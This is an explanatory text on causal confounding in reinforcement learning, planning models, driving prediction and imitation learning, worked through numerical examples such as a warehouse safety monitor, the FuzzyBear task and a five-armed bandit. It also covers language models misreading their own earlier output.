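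But the shop has to keep paying the manager. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore consider systems that may consult a person only part of the time, such as a car that asks its driver for input during at most 10% of a journey. In the shop, asking on a tenth of the days would raise the total from 8.2 to 8.28. In their simulations, programs that could ask 10%, 50% or 90% of the time earned more the more often they could ask, and the 90% program earned nearly as much as one that always asked.

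### Whether this can happen to a program

Bareinboim and colleagues call the casino "far from contrived" and cite cognitive science research suggesting that people are often unaware of why they act. This is a good reason to take the case seriously for people and for programs that advise them or learn from them, but a weaker one for a program that learns from its own actions. If drink and lights affect a program's choice, they must have reached it as inputs, which engineers can log. With both logged and enough random exploration, plain counting would reproduce all eight payouts in the casino's table, and the intention would add no information.

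So the casino is artificial for a program with a complete log, but a program whose log omits the policy's memory or some of its inputs is in the gambler's position. For example, the company that runs a chat program can add instructions that users never see, and a dataset built from the visible conversation will lack them. Similarly, a robot's policy may read a wheel-slip sensor while the log keeps only the camera images. If that robot slows down when its wheels slip, the log will show slow driving followed by skids, and a model trained on it may predict that driving slowly causes skids.

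When engineers can't log the missing input, they can partly make up for it, as in the casino example, by recording what the policy was about to do before anything overrides it. A program can do better than the gambler by recording the probability it gave to each action. These probabilities contain at least as much information about the missing input as the single action drawn from them, since the draw adds only randomness.

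### The action chosen and the action executed

In the interrupted plays, the gambler intends one action and may carry out another. The same happens when a supervisor stops a robot, a safety filter replaces a command, or a worn motor fails to execute one. Langlois and Everitt (2021) define a decision process for such cases in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They call the agent's own rule for choosing actions the virtual policy and the rule that describes the executed actions the empirical policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) represents the decision and the possibly overridden action as separate nodes in the causal diagram. The decision affects the next state only through that action.

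A log with a single column headed "action" could contain either one, and the choice matters for the transition model. Here is a constructed example. A warehouse robot decides by coin toss whether to drive fast or slowly. A safety monitor changes fast to slow whenever the floor is wet, which is half the time, and the log doesn't record the state of the floor. On dry floors the robot spills its load on 10% of fast trips and 5% of slow ones. On wet floors the figures are 60% and 20%. In 400 trips we get:

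| Floor | Speed chosen | Speed executed | Trips | Spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Fast | Fast | 100 | 10 |
| Dry | Slow | Slow | 100 | 5 |
| Wet | Fast | Slow | 100 | 20 |
| Wet | Slow | Slow | 100 | 20 |

The two possible logs lead to opposite conclusions about which speed is safer:

| | Spills when fast | Spills when slow |
|---|---|---|
| Log holds the chosen speed | 15% | 12.5% |
| Log holds the executed speed | 10% | 15% |
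| True rates with the monitor switched off | 35% | 12.5% |

The first line gives the correct effects of choosing each speed while the monitor is running, because a coin flip determined the speed. The second line is confounded because the wet floor caused both the slow driving and many of the spills, so fast driving looks safer than it is. An engineer who relied on that line might remove the monitor as a nuisance, and 35% of the fast trips would then end in a spill.

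In this warehouse, do(fast) is ambiguous because it could set either the command or the speed of the wheels. Langlois and Everitt point out that if we record the action before the monitor changes it, the change becomes part of the transition dynamics. A model of chosen actions is therefore a model of the warehouse and the monitor together, and it goes out of date when someone adjusts the monitor. They add that this approach works only if the change depends on what the policy proposes in the current state. If a supervisor also checks how the policy would behave in other situations, the same choice in the same state can have different results after a policy update.

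A model of executed actions can stay correct when the monitor changes, but only if the log includes whatever the monitor responded to. If engineers logged the state of the floor, they could read off the correct rates for both speeds on dry floors and for slow driving on wet ones. Without a floor sensor, logging both the chosen speed and the driven speed would partly help, since any trip on which the robot chose fast but drove slowly must have been on a wet floor. The 35% rate for fast driving on wet floors would still have to come from another source, because the monitor never allowed such trips in this warehouse.

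## A planning model that omits what the policy saw

An agent can log every input it acted on and still plan with a confounded model if engineers leave some of those inputs out of the model. They often do this on purpose because the inputs take a lot of computation to predict.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an example called FuzzyBear. An agent walks into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it is, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging a teddy earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, and running earns 0. In a second version, the agent can also stay at home and earn 0.6.

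Suppose the agent has learned to act sensibly but not perfectly, so that it hugs 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. In 400 visits (an invented number) we get:

| Bear | Visits | Hugs | Reward from these hugs | Reward if the agent hugged every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy | 200 | 180 | 180 | 200 |
| Grizzly | 200 | 20 | −10 | −100 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 170 | 100 |

Now the agent is at home and uses a model to decide whether to go out. The model predicts the reward from the sequence of actions alone. For "visit, then hug", it has learned to predict 170/200, or 0.85. This is more than the 0.6 for staying at home, so the planner sends the agent to the forest. If the agent then hugs whichever bear it meets, it will earn 100/400, or 0.25, on average. Even if it looks at the bear first and always acts correctly, it will earn only 0.5, which is still less than it would have earned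 at home.

Like the shots the hockey coach watched, a recorded hug is evidence about the situation, while a planned hug is not. Unlike the coach, who couldn't see who was injured, this agent saw every bear and produced all the data itself.

To fix this, the model would have to predict the bear as well as take it as an input, because an agent at home doesn't yet know which bear it will meet. That is easy with two bears, but if the agent observes the world through a camera, the model would have to generate a plausible image for every step of every plan, including many irrelevant details. Engineers therefore often use a partial model, which predicts later outcomes from actions without all the observations those actions depended on.

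### The behaviour policy inside the prediction

We can derive what such a model learns. Let s0 be the starting state, a0 the visit, s1 the bear, a1 the hug and r the reward. The behaviour policy π(a1 | s1) is the probability that the agent hugs a given bear. First we split the prediction by bear:

P(r | s0, a0, a1) = Σ_s1 P(s1 | s0, a0, a1) · P(r | s1, a1)

The first factor on the right is the probability of each bear, given that the agent hugged it. By Bayes' rule,

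P(s1 | s0, a0, a1) = P(s1 | s0, a0) · π(a1 | s1) / Σ_s′ P(s′ | s0, a0) · π(a1 | s′)

For the teddy, this is 0.5 · 0.9 / (0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1) = 0.9, so the average reward is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−0.5) = 0.85. The interventional probability has no π in it:

P(r | s0, do(a0), do(a1)) = Σ_s1 P(s1 | s0, a0) · P(r | s1, a1)

Here each bear has a weight of 0.5, which gives 0.25. The two expressions agree if the agent hugs both bears equally often, because π then cancels. An agent that acted at random would therefore learn a correct partial model. But Rezende and colleagues point out that an agent needs an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting parts of a complex environment by acting at random.

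The model gets worse as the agent improves. If the agent picks the right action with probability p for either bear, the learned value of "visit, then hug" is 1.5p − 0.5. This is correct at p = 1/2, but it exceeds the value of staying at home, 0.6, once p passes 73%. It reaches 1 for a perfect agent, because that agent never hugs a grizzly.

The same model still forecasts correctly for an agent that doesn't change its behaviour. Half of the visits end in a hug with an average reward of 0.85 and half in an escape with a reward of 0, so the overall average is 0.425, which is what this agent receives in the forest. The planner's error is that it assigns an expected reward of 0.85 to a hug on every visit.

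### A variable between the state and the action

To repair the model, Rezende and colleagues add a variable z that lies between the agent's internal state and its action, so that the state can influence the action only through z. One candidate is the action the agent intends before random exploration changes it. The model learns to predict z, and then to predict the reward from z and the action together. The back-door adjustment gives

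P(r | s0, a0, do(a1)) = Σ_z P(z | s0, a0) · P(r | s0, a0, z, a1)

In most applications, finding a suitable z requires justifying a causal diagram. Here the relevant part of the diagram is the agent's own program, so its engineers can pick a point in the computation to use as z.

Suppose a coin toss replaces the agent's intention on one visit in ten (an invented rate), so that the agent sometimes hugs a bear it meant to run from. The model can then learn all four average rewards:

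| Intention | Share of visits | Chance that the bear is a teddy | Reward for hugging | Reward for running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 50% | 90% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 50% | 10% | −0.35 | 0 |

Hugging regardless of the intention is worth 0.5 · 0.85 + 0.5 · (−0.35) = 0.25, which is the correct value. The best plan in the forest is to follow the intention, which is worth 0.425, so the planner keeps the agent at home. The gambler in the casino used her intention in the same way, but she already had one when she chose. Here the agent is still at home and has no intention yet, so the model has to simulate that too.

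Another candidate for z is the vector of action probabilities. In this example, the probability of hugging is 90% when the bear is a teddy and 10% when it is a grizzly, so the vector identifies the bear exactly and the planner can find the policy worth 0.5. The agent's whole internal state would also work, but it may be almost as hard to predict as the images the engineers wanted to avoid. An intended action has few possible values, so it is easy to model and limits the number of branches a planner has to search.

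The repair requires exploration. If the agent always did what it intended, the data would contain none of the cases used to estimate the −0.35. The repair also limits the model to evaluating policies that depend only on the starting state, the earlier actions and the values of z. Testing a policy that uses other observations requires collecting data with that policy and retraining the model. A full model that generates every observation doesn't have this restriction, but it is slow.

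### Tests of the repair

Rezende and colleagues first calculated what each type of model would learn from 500 randomly generated policies in FuzzyBear, assuming perfect training. When z was the intended action, the best plan's value was never lower than what the behaviour policy earned, and the agent could always achieve it in the real environment. Some of the random policies were so bad that the best plan was to do the opposite of the intention. The uncorrected model became less realistic as the behaviour policy improved. For a perfect policy without exploration, it predicted a value of 1, twice the most an agent can earn in FuzzyBear.

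They also trained neural networks on the version with the home option. In one experiment, the behaviour policy went to the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9, as in the example above. They then trained a new policy entirely on experience simulated by either the uncorrected or the corrected model. Over 50 runs, the policy trained in the uncorrected model had a predicted return above 0.6 but earned less. The policy trained in the corrected model earned 0.6, as predicted. In another experiment, a planner searched a tree of possible futures. The uncorrected model misled it only at a search depth of three or more. A depth of three covers a decision, a chance event and a second decision, which is the first decision with a cause missing from the model.

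MiniPacman, a simplified version of the arcade game in which the ghosts move randomly, was a harder test. All models learned from the same pretrained policy, so differences in exploration could not explain the results. The uncorrected model led to visibly lower scores with both search methods.

The last environment was a three-dimensional T-shaped maze where food appears at random on the left or the right. The models received three opening frames that didn't show the food, then simulated what followed. A trained agent turns towards the food, so the uncorrected model learned that turning leads to food and generated it too often. The corrected model, which used action probabilities as z, generated food in about half of its simulations, the correct proportion. Later in training, it also began to generate food too often, because the agent's policy had become nearly deterministic and no longer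 tried the wrong turn. Rezende and colleagues conclude that the agent has to keep exploring while the model trains.

### MuZero and random events

MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019 that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with a partial model. The model predicts rewards and future values from the current state and a sequence of actions, without taking in or generating any intermediate observations. This causes no problem in chess, because the position and the moves determine every later position. When chance events occur along the way and the agent responds to them, the model has the FuzzyBear problem.

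MuZero still did better in random environments than Rezende and colleagues expected, so they examined its search trees. Its value for the first action is correct because the model's inputs include the state that led to that action. In the example above, it would assign 0.425 to visiting the forest and 0.85 to visiting and then hugging. The search averages values from all depths, so the correct value limits the error, though it counts for less as the number of simulations grows. The search also gives more weight to actions that are more likely under the agent's learned policy, which keeps the planner out of the forest unless the agent usually goes there.

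These features only reduce the bias. The corrected version puts chance nodes in the search tree, with one branch for each possible z, weighted by its predicted probability. Stochastic MuZero, a 2022 successor to MuZero, also adds chance events to the tree. After each action, its model predicts a code for what happened next and continues from there. If the code distinguishes a teddy from a grizzly, the model no longer omits what the policy responded to.

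### Different states with the same reading

An older problem also makes a learner's estimates depend on its behaviour. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) studies agents that treat the current sensor reading as the state, without trying to infer the hidden state of their environment. Different states can produce the same reading, which is called state aliasing.

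Q-learning, one of the methods Singh and colleagues analysed, keeps a table with a value for each action in each state. When the agent observes the full state, the table converges to the same values however the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. They proved that with aliased states, the result depends on the policy the agent follows while learning. Each entry becomes an average over the hidden states, weighted by how often the agent was in each one when it got that reading and took that action.

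In a constructed example, a robot's sensor gives the same reading in two corridors. Turning left leads to the charger 90% of the time in the first corridor and 10% in the second. A robot that gets 80% of these readings in the first corridor will learn that turning left leads to the charger 74% of the time, while one that gets 20% of them there will learn 26%.

The turn isn't confounded here, unlike the hug. If the robot's choices depend only on the reading, a left turn is no evidence about which corridor it is in, and 74% is the real effect of turning left for a robot that moves around as the first one did. But a planner that uses this figure to choose a new route may change how the robot moves around, which would make the figure invalid.

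Confusing two states can reduce an agent's reward by an arbitrarily large amount. In an example by Singh and colleagues, each of two aliased states has one action that gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, and one that gives −R and leaves it where it is. The rewarded action differs between the states. An agent that could tell them apart would get R at every step. An agent that always responds to the reading with the same action gets R at most once and then −R at every step. Choosing between the two actions at random, with equal probability, would do better, averaging zero.

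### Other drivers and one's own future path

A self-driving car has to predict what other drivers will do, which depends partly on what the car does. If its predictions ignore its own plan, it may wait for a gap that would only open once it began to merge. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) wanted a model that could answer questions such as "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Their model takes one car's whole future path as input and predicts the paths of the others. They trained it on 19 million recorded scenes, using the path the car actually drove as the input. Including this path reduced the average error by about 10%, from 3.49 to 3.14.

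Some of that improvement may come from treating our car's action as a cause of the other driver's choice when it was a response to it. Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters (invented figures), the other driver gives way in 30 and goes first in 70. Our driver sees which is happening and drives through in 28 of the 30 cases and in 2 of the 70. The other driver therefore gave way in 28 of the 30 recordings in which our car drove through, or 93%. But if a planner makes the car drive through every time, and the other drivers decide before they see it, only 30% will give way. The driver who gives way corresponds to the teddy bear in the earlier example, and driving through corresponds to the hug.

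Tolstaya and colleagues also used the model to score how strongly two cars interact. Their score is the mutual information between the two future paths, which measures how much knowing one path reduces uncertainty about the other. The score helps find busy scenes in a large dataset, which was one of their aims. But it is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a car that brakes for us from a car that we brake for.

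Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, argue that a planner should not use predictions conditioned on the car's whole planned path, because they describe how other drivers would behave if they knew the plan in advance. Real drivers can only react to what the car has already done.

Tang and colleagues demonstrate the difference with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The human-driven car is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot car at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot plans to accelerate at 5 metres per second squared until it reaches 10 metres per second. It would reach the crossing point after 1.75 seconds, about an eighth of a second before the human car if the human kept a constant speed. To get the conditional prediction, they simulated encounters between two human-driven cars and weighted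 each one by how well the second car's motion matched the robot's plan. In these weighted encounters, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When they made the robot carry out the plan regardless, the human sometimes didn't yield, and otherwise braked much later than predicted.

They then looked for the same error in Trajectron++, a published prediction model, using real traffic recordings from the nuScenes dataset. Their test relies on the fact that where another car is two seconds from now cannot depend on what our car does after that. They divided our car's six-second path into three equal parts and measured how much each part improved the prediction of the other cars' first two seconds. They used the Shapley value, which averages the improvement from adding one part over all combinations of the others.

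| | Gain from seconds 0–2 of our path | Gain from seconds 2–4 | Gain from seconds 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0148 | 0.0049 | 0.0044 |
| After the repair | 0.0053 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |

In the original model, nearly 40% of the gain came from parts of the path that our car had not yet driven. The averages are small and vary a lot between scenes, probably because close interactions make up only a small part of ordinary traffic.

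Trajectron++ received the planned path both step by step and as a summary of the whole. To repair it, Tang and colleagues blocked the summary where it influenced predictions. The typical distance between predicted and real paths hardly changed. But on a measure of the probability the model had assigned to the real paths, the original was 13.4% better than a model without our car's path, and the repaired version only 4.8% better. A benchmark based on this measure would therefore rank the faulty model above the repaired one. The faulty model predicts the recordings better because the drivers in them were reacting to each other. Tang and colleagues propose requiring models to pass the timing test before anyone compares their accuracy. They didn't test how often the error leads to collisions.

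### How planners in 2026 use the car's own plan

Recent planners avoid this error by predicting traffic one step at a time. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, write the probability of the other cars' movements as a product over steps:

P(y_1, …, y_T | plan) = Π_k P(y_k | x_0, …, x_(k−1), y_0, …, y_(k−1))

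In this formula, x is our car's planned state and y is the state of the other cars. The formula omits the road layout and earlier traffic, which are also inputs to the model. Each prediction depends only on the part of the plan that our car would have carried out by then.

*INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) uses the same underlying traffic model, SMART, which generates short segments of movement for every car in turn, much as a language model generates words. After each step, the segment generated for our own car is overwritten with the one from its plan. This is an intervention, although the paper calls it exact conditioning. Conditioning on the plan would require giving more weight to simulations in which a human driver would have been likely to choose it, such as those in which the other cars gave way. Overwriting omits this weight, just as do(a) removes the action's own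 factor from the product of probabilities.

Their tests in simulated traffic suggest that including the car's own plan in the predictions helps with lane changes, but not with difficult scenarios in general. In 30 lane-change scenarios, their planner scored 89.07, and 4.36 points less when its predictions left out the plan, mostly because the car made less progress. On a collection of generally difficult scenarios, it scored 0.14 points higher without the plan.

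To save time, INTERACT predicts the traffic once for each of five rough plans, then refines each plan while keeping its prediction fixed. A penalty keeps each refined plan close to the original. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed this penalty, the car made more progress, but its score for keeping a safe time to collision fell by 6 to 7 points. The planner was exploiting reactions predicted for a different path.

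Predicting in the right order doesn't guarantee safe driving either. Mustafa and colleagues compared their planner with four alternatives built on the same traffic model. When merging from a slip road, theirs had no collisions in 20 simulated runs. Three planners that also took the car's own plan into account, but handled uncertainty about the other drivers less fully, crashed in 15% to 25% of runs. With so few runs, the difference between no crashes and three could be chance. Mustafa and colleagues attribute the crashes to the planners overestimating how cooperative other drivers would be. One of the three, for example, considered only the most likely path for each car. The error that Tang and colleagues describe can't be the cause, since all the planners predicted step by step.

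Step-by-step prediction also can't correct for causes that the recordings omit. Suppose our driver moves forward because another driver waves. If the recordings contain only positions and speeds, a model will learn that other cars stop when ours moves forward, even though it uses only the past. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, make the general point that including an action in a model's inputs doesn't establish how the world would respond to an action nobody took. They call for explicit causal assumptions, supported where possible by controlled experiments or interactive simulation. On a test track, for instance, engineers could choose at random when the car moves forward.

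## A sequence model that imitates a better-informed expert

A model that predicts what a good driver will do next can also drive, if the car does what the model predicts. This is imitation learning, which requires records of someone doing the task well but no reward. The models are often sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from all the earlier ones, as a language model does with words.

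The method can fail when the person in the records knew something that the records omit. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan et al., 2022) describes drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice. In recordings of these drivers, fast driving is good evidence of a dry road. Now suppose a model trained on these recordings drives a car without access to the forecast and happens to set off fast. If it treats its own speed as the same evidence, it will infer that the road is dry and keep driving fast.

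This error, called self-delusion, is treating one's own action as evidence about a hidden fact that did not influence it. The gambler in the casino made the opposite mistake. Drink and lights did influence her choice, but she ignored the evidence it provided.

### Prize or frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, so a model trained on them learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize.

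Both predictions are correct for the expert. But when the model has to choose a box itself, it doesn't know where the prize is. It imitates the expert's habits and picks at random, say box 1. It then predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the correct probability is 1/2.

Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the opened box. The expert's rule makes P(a = 1 | θ = 1) equal to 1 and P(a = 1 | θ = 2) equal to 0. By Bayes' rule, seeing the expert open box 1 gives

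P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 · 1) / (1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0) = 1

When the learner chooses, its own rule replaces the expert's. It opens box 1 with some probability Q that is the same wherever the prize is, so Q cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 · Q) / (1/2 · Q + 1/2 · Q) = 1/2

The back-door adjustment then gives the chance of finding a prize as 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2.

The same comparison works after the learner has seen an outcome o. With ∝ meaning "in proportion to", the two posteriors (the probabilities of θ after the evidence) are

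P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two formulas differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the expert's probability of taking the action. The calculation should include this factor only when the expert, not the learner, took the action. The learner can still learn from the outcome of its own action. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, the lower formula implies that the prize is in box 2. The upper formula gives zero divided by zero, because no expert ever found a frog.

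### Five arms

Another example from Ortega and colleagues shows that the delusion can last for many rounds. A slot machine has five arms, each equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

Suppose that the learner's first pull is arm 3 and it pays nothing. The probability that arm 3 is the best one was 20% before the pull. Afterwards it is

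with the pull as evidence: (0.2 · 0.6 · 0.25) / (0.2 · 0.6 · 0.25 + 4 · 0.2 · 0.1 · 0.75) = 0.03/0.09 = 33%

with the pull as an intervention: (0.2 · 0.25) / (0.2 · 0.25 + 4 · 0.2 · 0.75) = 0.05/0.65 = 7.7%

So if the pull counts as evidence, arm 3 looks better after failing to pay than it did before. Counting cases shows that each figure is right for somebody. Take 1,000 games in which the expert's first pull was arm 3 and 1,000 in which the learner's was (invented totals):

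| | Expert pulled arm 3 | Learner pulled arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which arm 3 is the best arm | 600 | 200 |
| Unpaid pulls among these | 150 | 50 |
| Games in which another arm is best | 400 | 800 |
| Unpaid pulls among these | 300 | 600 |
| Arm 3 is best, as a share of all unpaid pulls | 150/450 = 33% | 50/650 = 7.7% |

The expert's choice of arm 3 is strong evidence that it is the best arm, and one pull without a reward doesn't outweigh that. The learner's own choice isn't evidence about which arm is best.

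Under the expert's rule, a pull of arm 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best arm, relative to any one other arm, by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the pull doesn't pay, that result divides the odds by 3, so each unpaid pull doubles them overall. If the learner keeps pulling arm 3 and it never pays, the probability that it is the best arm changes as follows.

| Unpaid pulls of arm 3 in a row | Pulls count as evidence | Pulls count as interventions |
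|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round runs for each method, with arm 1 as the best arm. When the agent treated its own pulls as evidence, it settled on arm 1 in one run. In another, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds, though that arm paid only five times, and in the third it pulled arm 2 in 14 rounds. When the agent treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several arms in every run and then moved to arm 1, which it pulled in 25 of the 30 final rounds (10 per run).

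These runs used the exact formulas. Vuorio and colleagues repeated the experiment with a neural network that had a memory and learned only from the expert's games. By learning the records correctly, the network also learned the delusion. It closely matched the formula that treats pulls as evidence, so it predicted the expert well but did much worse than the expert when it had to choose for itself over 100 rounds.

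Playing longer doesn't reliably help. A learner that is almost sure of a wrong arm pulls it in 60% of rounds and the best arm in 10%. Averaged over these pulls and their payouts, the learner's odds for the wrong arm against the best one grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied how often the expert errs and how often the feedback misleads, and let the learners play 2,000 rounds. The learner that treated its pulls as the expert's either matched the expert or failed, depending on these two rates, with a sharp boundary between success and failure. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random and stayed with it, so it was right in one game out of five. The learner that treated its pulls as interventions matched the expert wherever the feedback contained any information.

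The growth calculation explains the boundary. If the expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time, the growth turns into decline when feedback misleads in fewer than about 14% of rounds. If the expert pulls it only 40% of the time, the threshold is about 27%. A more reliable expert is more dangerous to imitate because each pull counts as stronger evidence of which arm is best, so more reliable feedback is needed to overrule it.

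### Acting on a guess and asking for an outcome

The correct posterior also tells an imitator how to act while it is unsure. It should pull each arm as often as the expert would, averaged over the hypotheses about which arm is best:

P(next a) = Σ_θ P(a | θ) · P(θ | do(past actions), past outcomes)

With many hypotheses the sum may be hard to compute, but the learner can make the same choice by drawing one hypothesis at random according to its probability, then doing what the expert would do if it were true. This is Thompson sampling, the bandit algorithm that did poorly in the casino. Ortega and colleagues point out that it follows from the formula here, whereas bandit researchers often present it as a rule of thumb.

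After the unpaid pull, the learner draws the hypothesis "arm 3 is best" with probability 7.7% and each of the other four with probability 23.1%. Once the expert's errors are included, the probability that it pulls arm 3 again is 13.8%. If it had counted its first pull as evidence about which arm is best, this probability would have been 26.7%. The learner chose that pull by acting on a guess, so it must update its beliefs only on the payout, not on its choice of arm.

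Under broad conditions, this policy converges to the expert's. Vuorio and colleagues note that it may take longer than necessary, because finding the hidden fact quickly can require deliberate exploration. For example, a driver who knows the forecast doesn't need to brake to test for ice, so a car that only imitates such drivers won't do it either.

Other sequence models, such as the Decision Transformer of 2021, train on records that include the final result, then choose actions by predicting which ones go with a good result. This method fails for the same reason as the imitator in the box game if a hidden fact influenced both the result and the expert's actions.

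In a constructed example, a fisher knows the forecast. On calm days she sails far out and catches ten crates, and on stormy days she stays near the shore and catches three. Half the days are calm, and her log omits the weather. A program that uses the log to find the actions that go with ten crates will always select sailing far out, which takes the boat into a storm on half the days. A catch of ten crates in the log is evidence of a calm sea, but a goal of ten crates is not, because it was set without information about the weather. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the choice of a goal as one more action by the learner.

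A model can also mispredict its own later moves. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-round game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and all other sequences lose. If the records come from players who picked at random, then on average one game in eight is won with three diamonds and two in eight are won after an opening heart. A model trained on these records and asked for a winning game therefore opens with a heart two times out of three.

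Yet if the model did open with a diamond, it would always pick two more, because the player did so in every recorded win that opened with a diamond. It avoids the best opening because most of the recorded players would have wasted it. The hidden fact here is how well the player will play later. Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence.

### Asking the expert

If the expert is available during training, a method that Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching repairs this directly. The learner predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then says what they would do in the learner's situation. The less probability the learner gave to the expert's answer, the larger its penalty. The expert's answer is used only to set this penalty, and the game continues from the learner's action.

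The table of games shows why this works. After an unpaid first pull of arm 3, the learner is in one of the 650 games in the right-hand column. The expert would name arm 3 in 60% of the 50 games where it is best and in 10% of the other 600. That makes 90 games, or 13.8%, which is the frequency that Thompson sampling requires. A learner trained on the expert's own games would see a second pull of arm 3 in 120 of 450 cases, which is the deluded 26.7%. The expert applies the same rule in both cases, and the frequencies differ because the learner made the first pull in one and the expert made it in the other.

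Records alone can't provide these answers. Suppose that in one recorded game the expert pulled arm 2, while the learner would have pulled arm 3. The record doesn't show what reward arm 3 would have given, or what the expert would have done next. Using a recorded game that begins with arm 3 doesn't help, because in that game arm 3 is more likely to be the best arm. A larger collection of games has the same bias. The same problem arises for language model agents that learn from expert records of tool use.

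In 2021 Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Vuorio and colleagues give a partial solution for a hidden fact that stays fixed throughout each recording. It requires every recording to be long enough for the expert to try every action in every state repeatedly, and few real recordings are that thorough. From such recordings, a learner can work out both how each environment responds and how each expert behaves. It can then imitate the experts whose environments respond as its own does.

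In the practical method, the learner first explores the environment without the expert and learns to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. It then applies this inference to the expert's recordings and learns what the expert did for each inferred value. The experiments covered three simulated tasks, including one in which only the expert knows whether a spacecraft's left and right engine controls are swapped. The method matched a learner that could question the expert in two of the tasks and came close in the third. Plain imitation of the recordings did much worse in all three.

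Imitation can sometimes succeed even though the expert saw more than the learner. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, 2022) give a test on the causal diagram for whether the available records and assumptions are enough to imitate the expert successfully.

### When the delusion disappears

As in the hockey example, the two formulas agree if the learner sees what the expert saw, for instance because each box has a label. The harm is also small if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact. For example, when a camera shows a road covered in ice, the car's speed adds almost no information about the ice.

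In between, the outcome depends on how much of the evidence about θ comes from the environment's responses rather than the expert's actions. Vuorio and colleagues expect large delusions when the expert always acts the same way in a given situation and the environment is noisy, or when the hidden fact always affects the expert's behaviour but affects the environment only in some places. Ice may be an example of the second case, since cautious drivers slow down for the whole trip, while the road may feel different only on a few bends.

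### Ordinary accumulation of errors

Imitators also have a more familiar problem, compounding errors, which can occur even when no fact is hidden from them. For example, a car may drift slightly towards the verge, where the expert never drove. The records contain no example of how to steer back, so the next error may be larger. Records that include recoveries would help.

More records of the expert would not prevent self-delusion. In the bandit, the expert sometimes pulls each arm and each arm sometimes pays, so a large enough set of records contains every possible sequence of pulls and payouts, and the learner never meets an unfamiliar history. Its predictions are still wrong for histories it produced itself, even though they are right for identical histories that the expert produced.

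Swamy and colleagues describe both failures as a difference between the data a learner trains on and the data it later meets. This description also fits the bandit, as long as the data include the hidden arm, because the same history goes with different best arms depending on who made the pulls. It also explains why one remedy can address both failures. In DAgger, an older training method, the expert gives advice on situations that the learner's own actions have led to. Its inventors wanted to stop small errors from growing, but it closely resembles counterfactual teaching, and it removed the confounding in all three of Vuorio and colleagues' simulated tasks.

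More information about the past distinguishes the two problems, because it should help a learner that has lost its way but gives a deluded learner more of its own actions to misread. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated robot to run at a target speed that only the expert knew, though the learner could see whether it was above or below the target. Adding the last five steps to the learner's input made plain imitation worse, but not DAgger. Developers of self-driving cars had reported a similar problem, in which a model given a history tends to repeat its last steering, braking or acceleration action.

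A long task can also fail when the errors are unrelated. A program that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, has only about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. So to show that a language model's own output misleads it, researchers need evidence that the error rate per step rises and that the earlier output causes the rise.

### Language models and their own earlier text

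Most of the text that language models learn from was written by people who knew things the text doesn't mention. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that is uncertain who wrote a research paper and picks the name Maxwell at random. In human writing, a sentence that names the author is good evidence of who the author is, so the model may continue as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of earlier errors with a simple arithmetic task. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

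They then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share was wrong. Because the researchers set this share, any change in accuracy as it varies is an effect of the errors. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the length almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

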